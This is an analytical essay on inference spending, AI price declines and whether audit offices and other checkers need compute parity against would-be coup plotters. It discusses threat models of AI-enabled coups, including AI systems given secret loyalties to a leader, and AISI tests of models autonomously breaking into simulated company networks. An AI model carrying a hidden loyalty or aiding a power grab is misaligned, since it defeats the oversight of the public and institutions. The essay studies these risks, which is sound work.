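# Inference spending, falling AI prices and whether those who check power need equal compute

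## Why might someone who checks power need as much computing power as the person being checked?

Courts, legislatures, newspapers, auditors and rival firms limit what powerful people can do, mostly by finding out what they are doing and then publishing it, ruling against it or refusing to cooperate. As governments and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) for more of their work, these bodies will probably need AI of their own to keep doing this, and they will usually have less of it. Some researchers worry that a person with far more AI than everyone else could use that advantage to take over a country. But AI gets cheaper very quickly, so a small newspaper may be able to afford a system this year that was the best in the world last year. The question of how much AI the checking side needs could be called "checker parity", though this is not an established term.

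### An audit office and a ministry

In a hypothetical example, a national audit office that can spend $200,000 a year on AI has to examine an interior ministry that spends $200 million, a thousand times as much. The ministry uses AI to draft contracts, answer letters and advise the minister on politics. The auditors suspect that the minister is building a private force through the ministry's purchases, with drones listed as traffic equipment and software for tracking opponents listed as a payroll system. The archive holds 40,000 contracts, and the auditors, unlike the minister, don't know which ones matter.

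These figures are invented, but real audit offices do work on a small scale. The OECD consulted 15 audit institutions for *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* and found that they were at an early stage with AI, with a gap between their pilot projects and the tools auditors use every day. Fragmented data and a shortage of technical staff held them back. In *Robotic auditing already in Lithuania*, the National Audit Office of Lithuania described Finauto, an automated system that evaluates one institution's data in 15 minutes, a task that used to take an auditor four to eight hours. The office expects to save at least 2,000 auditor-hours a year, which is a real gain but equals only about one person's working year.

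An auditor may not know how large the gap in computing power is. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the State Comptroller of Israel led twelve national audit offices in a joint review of how their governments prepare for AI. According to the resulting *2026 Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), fewer than half of the countries reported a clearly defined AI budget. Others included the money in wider digital spending, where it is hard to trace.

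### The basic terms

A checker is a person or body that tries to detect, expose, block or resist an illegitimate grab for power. The audit office is one, and so is a court that hears a case against the minister. The aggressor is whoever attempts the grab, and the discussion assumes that the aggressor has more or better AI than the checker. Here that is the minister, if the auditors' suspicions are right. (If they are wrong there is no aggressor at all, as in most audits.)

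Compute means computing power, measured in chips, in operations, or in the money that buys them. The office's $200,000 is one such measure, and the number of chips in the ministry's data centre is another. A checker has compute parity when it can use as much compute as the aggressor, either in total or on a given task. If parliament raised the office's AI budget to $200 million, the office would have parity in total compute.

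AI needs compute for training and for inference. To train a model, a developer runs it on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Neither the office nor the ministry has to do this, since both can use a model that someone else trained. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. An auditor who asks a model whether two invoices come from the same supplier is paying for inference.

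Providers price that use by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word. If each of the 40,000 contracts runs to 7,500 words, the archive holds 300 million words, or 400 million tokens. If a provider charged one dollar per million tokens, the office could put the whole archive through a model once for $400. The office can easily afford one quick reading, so the difficulty starts when it needs a more thorough one.

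Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. An ordinary model might look at the payroll contract and immediately reply that it seems normal. A reasoning model might first write thousands of tokens comparing the price with similar purchases and noting that the supplier has never sold payroll software. Those tokens cost money too. Inference scaling means getting better work out of a model by spending more compute when it runs. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) credit the technique with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

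A developer who releases a model with open weights publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. An audit office could download such a model and keep confidential files on its own machines, and no company could cut off its access during an investigation, but the office would still have to pay for the hardware.

### The argument about exclusive access

The case for worrying about unequal AI comes largely from *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 at Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at skills that help someone seize power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They name three ways such AI makes coups more likely. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone.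 People who build AI could give it a secret loyalty. And a few people could get exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, which is the danger most directly related to compute.

The argument is that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everybody had the same AI capabilities, because different actors could keep each other in check. On this view, the danger arises when the group has greater capabilities than everyone else.

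Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give three reasons to expect a large gap. The cost of developing a model at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so fewer organisations would be able to keep up. A government might merge the leading projects into one for security. And once AI can do AI research by itself, the first project to get there could pull further ahead of the rest. Davidson put a 40% chance on software improvements alone delivering three years of progress in the first four months after full automation. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, an early language model that was no use to most people, and ChatGPT. If that happened, an auditor who gets each model four months late could be a generation behind.

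The gap could also arise within a single project. Executives or senior officials might demand unrestricted access for themselves while AI replaces the human researchers who used to have it. In April 2025, no rule required companies to publicly disclose what their internal models could do, so outsiders might not learn that the gap existed.

Forethought lists some evidence against this picture. Between 2000 and 2020, four groups built the models with the highest training costs, and more than twenty groups have built such models since. It may be getting easier to catch up using modest amounts of compute, and thieves may spread frontier models by stealing their weights. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider these reasons weaker than the ones on the other side. That judgement matters because if a dozen developers stay roughly level and sell to anyone, the opening concession applies and the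 actors can check each other.

An outside auditor might also miss a secret loyalty in a model because the company that inserted it has much stronger AI. But the auditor might instead miss it for lack of access to the training data or the inside of the model, which more compute would not fix. Likewise, however much compute the audit office had, it could not check the ministry's contracts if the ministry refused to hand them over.

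In an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), the host, Daniel Filan, asked Davidson why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop the coup. If the plotters have exclusive access, everyone else has worse AI. But Davidson thinks exclusive access alone is a much less certain route to a coup than loyal AI systems. A president who persuades the country that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief doesn't need a brilliant AI to devise a strategy, because the plan is obvious. The most likely use of exclusive access would be to work out how to get loyal systems into place.

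Once the government's robots are in place, a checker's AI can do less. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that it could analyse and recommend, but it would have no legal authority to act within the government, and nobody outside could load it onto the government's robots. This suggests that a compute gap matters most earlier, during the political manoeuvring, when auditors can still report and courts can still expect people to obey them.

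### What "exclusive" means, and who should share

Exclusive access can mean having a better model than anyone else, having far more compute to run a model that others also have, or both. For AI that does AI research, Forethought recommends that no small group have much stronger capabilities than everyone else, "either via access to better models or access to more compute". On strategy and persuasion, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say that rules against misuse are especially important if many people can use a model but only a few have the inference compute to get its best performance.

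Someone with extra compute can run more copies of a model, or run fewer copies faster. One copy working around the clock at ten times human speed would do about 30 working days of human thinking in a day. Even if the minister and the auditors in the example rent the same model, the minister could have a thousand copies rewriting suspicious contracts and rehearsing answers to the auditors' questions while the auditors run one.

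The remedy that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose is to share frontier capabilities with several independent parties, so that no one gains an overwhelming advantage. If coups were the only danger, they would make everything public. But terrorists and hostile states could use some capabilities too, so the right degree of sharing depends on the capability:

- Strategic advice should usually be available widely.
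- Hacking ability should go first to the people who secure critical systems.
- The ability to do AI research should go to a project's employees and its auditors, who need it to find secret loyalties.
- Military capabilities should stay restricted, with more than one government body overseeing them.

Where developers withhold strategic capabilities from the public, Forethought would still give trusted groups and people the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. These could include regulators, legislators from several political parties, journalists and friendly foreign governments. If that is too much access, they should at least be able to read the logs of how others use the capabilities. This suits a checker with a small budget, because reading a record of what a minister asked an AI to do may take much less compute than the work itself.

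### Three kinds of parity

"Parity" can mean at least three things here, and people easily confuse them. For example, giving the audit office a login to the minister's model would make access equal but would not cover the cost of using it.

The first is having the same model. Two users of one model can spend very different amounts on it, so this is not strictly compute parity. A rich foreign government might also have as much compute as the aggressor but lack the aggressor's model, because the developer has never released it.

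Equal compute can also mean equal spending on one task. Suppose the minister's staff spend $5,000 on compute to disguise the drone contract. The office can afford to spend the same amount examining it, even though the ministry's total budget is a thousand times larger. But the office doesn't know which contract to pick. At $5,000 each, its whole annual budget covers 40 contracts out of 40,000. If the minister has disguised 20 contracts, the disguises cost $100,000, half the office's budget. Examining every contract with equal care would cost $200 million.

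Parity in total spending is the most demanding kind, and it would require the checker to spend $200 million, the same as the ministry's AI budget. A checker would need this much only if it had to match the aggressor on every task at once. An office that can narrow its search, using an employee's tip or a low-cost first reading that flags unusual suppliers, may need parity on only a few tasks.

### Two claims that pull in opposite directions

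One claim is that inference scaling makes compute matter more. If a reasoning model does better work the longer it runs, then of two people with the same model, the one who can pay to run it longer gets better answers. A minister with more compute could outthink auditors who use the same model. Open weights would not solve this, since the audit office would have a copy of the model but could not run it as much. The philosopher Toby Ord has made a similar argument, and people were still disputing in 2026 what it means for open weights.

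The other claim is that falling prices make compute matter less. The price at fixed capability, meaning the cost at a given date of reaching a stated level of performance, drops steeply from year to year, so the office can later buy for very little what only the ministry can afford today. If spotting a drone purchase behind a false label takes only a certain level of ability, the office just has to reach that level, however far ahead the ministry is. The outcome then depends on whether the minister can finish the job within the lag, the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and the office being able to use it.

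## How much better does a model get when more is spent on running it, and can spending make up for an older model?

The gain from spending more on inference depends heavily on the task, and a minister who can pay for a thousand times as much as the auditors doesn't get work that is a thousand times better. In tests from 2026, AI models solved some computer security problems only after using tens of millions of tokens, while on medical questions a budget hundreds of times larger than usual made almost no difference. More spending can also partly make up for a weaker model, but it does so inefficiently, and on the hardest tasks an older model may fail however much is spent.

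### How extra tokens improve the work

The simplest way to spend more is to let the model reason for longer. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for every token it writes, so when it answers directly, a hard question gets little more computation than an easy one. A reasoning model can use extra tokens to break the problem into parts, build on earlier results, and go back to correct mistakes. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a model of similar scale that answered directly would have needed ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model on some tests of science and mathematics.

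One can also run the model many times and keep the best result. Suppose it has a probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, fifty give 92%, and a hundred give more than 99%. If each attempt has a 1% chance, it takes 299 attempts to reach 95%. If each attempt has no chance of success, making more attempts doesn't help.

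This is only the chance that at least one of the answers is good, and someone still has to find it. Say the auditors run a model fifty times on the contract for traffic equipment, and one run produces a report that the goods are really drones. The fifty runs were worth paying for if the auditors can go to the warehouse and open a crate. If they can only pick one of the fifty reports at random, they are back to a 5% chance. Repetition also makes a false accusation more likely. If each run has a 2% chance of "finding" fraud in an honest contract, the chance of at least one false accusation in fifty runs is 64%.

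Correct answers are easier to identify in programming, because programmers can run a program and see whether it passes its tests. Where no such test exists, one option is to take the answer the model gives most often. This works if the model's wrong answers differ from one another, but not if it makes the same mistake every time. Another option is to have a second model judge the answers, though that model can also be wrong.

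Agents can also find mistakes as they work. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a programming environment, and act over many steps. If an auditor asks one to match payments to deliveries, it might write a small program, run it, see that the totals disagree, discover that one supplier appears under two names, and run the program again. Each round uses tokens, but the tool's output helps the agent correct itself. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs developers have it summarise its earlier work and carry on from the summary, which they call compaction.

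### What happened when testers raised the budgets

Much of the best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

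Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them, the researchers told the model after each submission whether its answer was right. In the other five, they only confirmed that they had received it. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The attempt ended when the model ran out of tokens, kept repeating the same answer, or was told that its answer was right. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, counting both the text the model read and the text it wrote.

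The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above what published tests usually allow. Where the usual budget is a range, the comparison starts from its upper end. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the usual budget and the larger one, so that the rows are comparable.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget and larger budget, in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
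|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | Answers to medical questions | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

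The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench came from using 10 million tokens instead of 7.3 million, an increase of only 37%. At that rate of improvement, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, so the small gain doesn't mean that extra spending has stopped helping. Results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On FrontierMath the gain was 11.7 points, plus or minus 11, on only twelve problems.

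The gain also depends heavily on the starting number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post on the same research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, though it doesn't specify whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. Most of the gain came before the 1.3 and 0.3 points shown in the table, which on their own could suggest that inference spending hardly matters for software.

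McFadyen and colleagues also used older AISI data from 71 short security exercises, in which a model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of the exercises only when given more than 10 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving at the 50 million limit.

A longer AISI test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on such networks and judged that results would probably keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models.

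### Why feedback matters so much

McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when they told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 points when they didn't. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where repeated submissions added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. A coding agent can learn a lot by running its code, so it has less need for outside feedback. On the other three benchmarks, they found no significant effect of feedback on whether a model eventually succeeded.

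They also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any one of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate rose from 42% with one long attempt to 61% with ten short ones. The formula for independent attempts gives a much higher figure, since ten tries at 42% each should almost always include a success. Part of the shortfall is because each short attempt had only a tenth of the tokens. Differences between the questions probably matter more. A model may get some questions right nearly every time and others never, and extra attempts don't help with the second group. The formula holds for a single task with its own p, so putting the average success rate into it gives a result that is much too high.

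HealthBench was unusual because longer attempts gained almost nothing, yet ten short ones raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. The researchers could always pick out the best of the ten answers using criteria that doctors had written for each conversation, which a patient at home would not have. When the researchers instead counted only a model's first or last submission, scores fell most on HealthBench, because models would replace a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

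Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps only if each attempt still has enough tokens to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts did better than one once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens, but on FrontierMath this took about 9 million. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of the newest did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt.

Only some auditing tasks give an agent feedback on its answers. It can check an invoice against a company register and learn at once whether the supplier exists. But if it has to judge whether a price is suspiciously high, it gets no signal when it is wrong, so extra inference may help much less.

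### The shape of the curve

In many of these tests, the score rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes this pattern for the security exercises. As a formula,

score = a + b · log10(budget)

where b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in the budget buys, and a is the score at a budget of one unit. Researchers call this a log-linear relationship, because the line is straight if the budget is on a logarithmic scale.

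AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A line through those two points has a b of about 18, so each doubling adds a little over 5 points. If the line continued, the model would succeed 35% of the time with 100 million tokens and 53% with a billion. Each further gain is much more expensive than the last, which is easy to miss on a chart. The 18 points gained between 2 million and 20 million tokens take 18 million extra tokens, and the next 18 points, from 20 million to 200 million, take 180 million.

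This shape arises partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI looked at 78 of its own security exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each. This minimum rose with the time a skilled human would take, following a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

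In round numbers, AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. These figures are loose, since they rise more steeply than the fitted exponents. But they help explain why the average score on a benchmark with tasks of many lengths rises steadily, as each larger budget lets the model finish some of the longer tasks.

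For the same reason, a tester with a small token budget will underestimate how long a task a model can handle. AISI measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the best models, the same increase in tokens raised it from roughly two hours to 14.

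At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. But if each of the 40,000 contracts in the ministry's archive needed a $10 attempt, the audit office would need $400,000, twice its yearly budget for AI.

A useful measure is cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. Suppose a $2 attempt works 1% of the time, a $10 attempt 20% of the time and a $60 attempt 24% of the time. The costs per success are $200, $50 and $250. In their joint study, AISI and the security firm Irregular also found that cost per success fell and then rose as the budget per attempt grew. With a very small budget hardly any attempts succeed, and with a very large one most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong.

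### Where the gains stop

The straight line can't go on forever, if only because no score can exceed 100%. The point where it flattens is the plateau. To locate it, McFadyen and colleagues took the gain from the last doubling of the budget and converted it into a rate per tenfold increase:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log10(2)

They treated a curve as roughly flat when g was below one percentage point. By this standard, every model's curve on HealthBench flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, none of the six models' curves had flattened by 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the curves of the two oldest models flattened early, while the later models mostly kept improving.

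Two models can stop improving as spending rises for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck after a few steps, probably because the remaining steps were too hard for it. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview had little room to improve because it had already completed most of the attack.

Models often start repeating themselves before they run out of tokens. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of unsuccessful attempts ended this way. The test setup may have caused some of these plateaus, because McFadyen and colleagues used one simple agent design for every model and cut off attempts that became repetitive. A better design might have made use of the remaining tokens, so they regard their results as a lower bound.

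More inference can even make results worse. Ruiloba Portilla compared published scores with the number of tokens used to get them and found that, in most half-year periods, the run with the most tokens didn't have the highest score. But the useful budget has generally grown from one period to the next. AISI saw a similar trend in its security exercises. Older models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from errors, so extra budget mostly added cost. Since November 2025, frontier models have been able to make good use of 10 to 50 times the budgets that testers typically allow.

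This matters for anyone who hopes to replace a better model with more spending, because the older model usually reaches its plateau first.

### What a weaker model needs to keep up

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson made an early estimate of how training and inference compute can replace each other. According to Ruiloba Portilla, they estimated that a developer can use a tenth of the training compute and keep performance about the same by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also cites them for an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of about ten.

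The exchange rate between training compute and inference compute can be bad in both directions. If you plot one against the other and join the combinations that give the same performance, the line is roughly L-shaped. Near the corner, a developer can swap one for the other at a tolerable rate. Far out along either arm, even a huge increase in one saves almost none of the other. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, likewise lets the two kinds of compute replace each other only between a minimum and a maximum amount of inference.

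Ruiloba Portilla tested the estimate on newer models while a fellow in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance programme. He grouped models by training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each level of inference. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million.

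Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are within the range from 2023.

Using 14 times as many tokens may take less than 14 times the compute, because a model with less training is usually smaller, and a smaller model does less computation per token. The groups also contain models from different developers and dates, so part of the apparent effect of training compute could come from better data or methods.

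A cleaner comparison is between two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The smaller has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token. The larger has 117 billion and uses 5.1 billion, and OpenAI used nine times as much compute to train it. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Each usually improved with more tokens, but the larger scored higher at every token budget.

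The gain from an extra token varied a lot between benchmarks for both models. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that deal with customers, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be bigger on harder benchmarks, though not in every case. If this holds generally, replacing a good model with a cheap one and more tokens works best on easy tasks, where the difference between the models matters least.

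For a developer, the exchange rate affects how to divide a budget, because training is a one-off cost and inference recurs with every answer. Suppose one model costs $100 million to train and one cent per answer, while another costs $10 million to train and 14 cents per answer. The second model saves $90 million on training but costs 13 cents more per answer, so it becomes the more expensive choice after about 700 million answers. An audit office doesn't train models, so it only has to choose between paying the going price for a new model and running an old one for longer, in the hope that the old one becomes good enough before its gains level off.

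The AISI data suggest that the newer model is often the better choice. Six of the security exercises take a human expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The recent model whose estimate rose to about four hours of human work had twenty times as many tokens, 50 million.

McFadyen and colleagues found that later models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. So the main benefit of a newer model was the extra tasks it could solve, and an owner of the older model might not be able to solve those by using more tokens. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks.

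### The network that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into

In December 2026 AISI reported a result that looks like a hard limit on how far spending can make up for an older model. It asked three OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, was the most difficult AISI had built so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

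Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the test in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, a closely related older model, needed 42.6 hours and cost more than twice as much, at $429. Sol failed every attempt, so the money spent running it would have produced no success.

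The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for hacking. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. In other ways the test was harder than earlier ones, because AISI had planted no weak route for the models to find and they had no internet access. The lack of human defenders is a good reason to doubt that a real company would be as easy to hack, but less of a reason to doubt that the Astra models are better than Sol.

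It is unclear whether Sol would have succeeded with more spending. Thesis9 gives costs for both Astra models but no budget for Sol. If AISI stopped Sol after 10 million tokens, we could infer little from its failure about how it would do with 100 million, as the results on The Last Ones show. Thesis9 also notes AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

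The number of attempts also matters. If Sol had twelve, like GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5% chance of success on each, it would still have failed all twelve more than half the time. At that rate, someone willing to pay for a hundred attempts would almost certainly have got in. If Sol's chance was zero, a million attempts wouldn't have helped, and twelve failures aren't enough to tell a 5% chance from zero.

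The comparison between Sol and Astra may partly reflect model size as well as age, because Sol is now the name of OpenAI's cheaper line of models. The age gap is also small, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Other tests suggest that the gap between newer and older models is large but not absolute. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 security challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that Sol came close to completing the whole attack on The Last Ones, which is easier than Zero Energy. An older model can be nearly as good as the best on one network and useless on a better-protected one, and its owner may find out which only after spending the money.

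## Does inference scaling favour the side with more compute?

Inference scaling favours the side with more compute if both sides use the same model on the same task and longer runs improve the work. But the lead is limited, and a side with less compute may be able to cancel it if it can pick a few tasks out of many. The advantage also depends on whether developers keep charging by the token for better answers or use the extra inference to train new models that are cheap to run.

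### Toby Ord's argument

Ord set out the argument in February 2025 in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. At the time, employees of leading AI companies were telling reporters that models much bigger than GPT-4 brought only modest gains, perhaps because the companies were running out of good text to train on, and OpenAI had shown that o1 performed better when it ran for longer. Ord asked what would change if most further progress came from spending more on each use of a model.

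His first premise is that inference can stand in for training. He offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Using 10,000 times the usual inference compute, an increase of four orders of magnitude, improves a model's performance as much as increasing its training compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude. Ord rounds this up to three in his example, where a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27.

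The second premise is that a developer pays for extra training only once, while users pay for longer runs with every answer. Anyone who gets hold of the weights gets the whole improvement from training. But to get the improvement from longer runs, a thief who steals the weights or a newspaper that downloads an open model still has to pay for those runs. Ord concludes that the weights matter less than they used to, and that open-weight models become both less useful and less dangerous.

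Inference scaling also means that richer users get better answers. Ord recalls Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coca-Cola, and no amount of money can get you a better one. AI was like that for a while, when everyone could get the same quality of help for about a dollar a day. Then OpenAI began charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference.

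In February 2025, Ord thought inference scaling could make open-weight models much less valuable to their users. By October, his revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), claimed only that inference scaling "somewhat" reduces the models' benefits and risks. He also added an exception for people who need excellent results on just a few tasks, such as someone seeking information about biological weapons. They can afford a lot of inference per task, so inference scaling gives them more models to choose from.

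The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that training has nearly stopped improving models. Ord presented this as one scenario among others, in which trained models stay near the level of GPT-4 (GPT-5 in his revision). But newer models have since solved tasks that older ones failed at, such as breaking into AISI's Zero Energy network. As long as that continues, the newest weights will remain valuable, and a well-funded aggressor will want both the best model and the longest inference runs.

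Ord also grants that many methods of inference scaling reach a plateau, but he expects developers to keep pushing that plateau further out. He notes that OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Pushing the plateau out would help the richer side, because a minister could spend more before the extra money stopped improving results.

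### What inference scaling takes away from the richer side

A model that needs a lot of inference can't do as many jobs at once. As soon as training ends, the chips that trained a frontier model can normally run many copies of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the number in the millions. If each copy needs a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, or the same number a hundred times slower.

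High inference costs probably hurt an aggressor more than a checker. A minister who wants to replace thousands of officials with loyal AI systems needs thousands of copies working every day, while an audit office might need three or four for one investigation. Ord adds that the first AI systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do. If so, politicians and safety researchers would have some time to see what the systems can do before anyone could afford to use them everywhere.

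Inference can also be spread across data centres, even in different countries, because each can handle separate questions, whereas training works best with all the chips in one place. A small state could rent capacity from several providers, and an aggressor would find it harder to cut them all off. But governments would also find it harder to notice someone secretly assembling a lot of compute. Ord expects data centre monitoring, chip export controls and customer identity checks by providers to become less effective.

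Inference scaling might also leave room for more developers. A company that spends heavily on training and almost nothing on each customer can undercut smaller rivals, so such industries tend to end up with a few firms. If each answer is expensive to produce, size matters less. With more developers, those who check power would have more places to buy a model, and one group would be less likely to control the only good one.

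The advantage most relevant to checkers is that a user can decide how much to spend on each task. Training a model with ten times the compute generally makes it more expensive to run on every task, but a user can spend 1,000 times the usual amount of inference on one hard problem without spending more on the rest. In an appendix on costs, Ord calculates that a developer could have a model write trillions of tokens on a single question before the bill was noticeable next to the cost of training. But even doubling the inference on every question could be expensive.

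### What a hundredfold budget buys

The log-linear formula from the tests of inference spending shows how large the richer side's lead is. Suppose one side has a budget B for a task and the other has 100B. With score = a + b · log10(budget), the difference between their scores is

b · log10(100B) − b · log10(B) = b · log10(100) = 2b

B cancels out, so the lead is 2b points whether the budgets are 1 million and 100 million tokens or 10 million and 1 billion, as long as both are below the plateau.

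AISI's example of a hacking task had a b of about 18. If auditors spend 2 million tokens on it, they succeed 5% of the time. If a minister spends 200 million, he succeeds about 41% of the time, assuming the line continues that far, which gives him a lead of 36 percentage points. On the advanced mathematics problems that McFadyen and colleagues used, b was about 12, so the lead would be 24 points. On their medical questions, it would be only 0.2 points.

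A plateau reduces the minister's lead. If performance on the hacking task stopped improving at 20 million tokens, his other 180 million would be wasted and he would be only 18 points ahead. If the auditors could also afford 20 million, he would have no lead at all.

Now suppose parliament raises the audit office's AI budget to $2 million, a hundredth of the ministry's $200 million. The ministry spreads its money evenly over its 40,000 contracts, or $5,000 each. The table compares the office with the ministry, assuming b is 18 and there is no plateau.

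| Contracts the office examines | Office's spending on each | Ministry's spending on each, relative to the office's | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | $50 | 100 times | Ministry, by 36 points |
| 4,000 | $500 | 10 times | Ministry, by 18 points |
| 400 | $5,000 | Equal | Nobody |
| 100 | $20,000 | A quarter | Office, by 11 points |

If a checker has a fraction r of the aggressor's compute and examines a fraction f of the tasks, the aggressor leads by b · log10(f/r). If the checker has a hundredth of the compute and examines a hundredth of the tasks, f/r is 1 and the lead is zero.

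This treats the two sides as taking the same test, but disguising a drone purchase and spotting the disguise are different tasks, and one may be much easier than the other. The minister also has no reason to spread his money evenly across all the contracts. If he has disguised 20 of them, he could spend $10 million on each, and the office could keep up only if extra inference stops helping at a low level of spending.

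### When a checker can choose its tasks

Examining 400 contracts thoroughly helps only if there are disguised contracts among them. Suppose a $50 examination uncovers a disguise 5% of the time and a $5,000 examination does so 41% of the time. If the office gives all 40,000 contracts the $50 examination, it has a 64% chance of uncovering at least one of the 20 disguises. If it instead gives 400 randomly chosen contracts the $5,000 examination, the chance is only 8%. The $5,000 examination is about eight times as likely to uncover a disguise, but the office is a hundred times less likely to examine any given disguised contract.

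So a checker should concentrate its spending only if it has some idea where to look. In this example, the thorough examinations would find more on average than the cheap ones only if a tip led the checker to include at least three of the 20 disguised contracts in the 400.

If cheap examinations wrongly flag 2% of honest contracts, the auditors get about 800 false alarms. It might be better to combine cheap and thorough examinations, spending $400,000 to read every contract at $10 each and the remaining $1.6 million to examine the 320 most suspicious ones thoroughly. How well this works depends on whether the cheap reading can rank a disguised contract above an odd but honest one.

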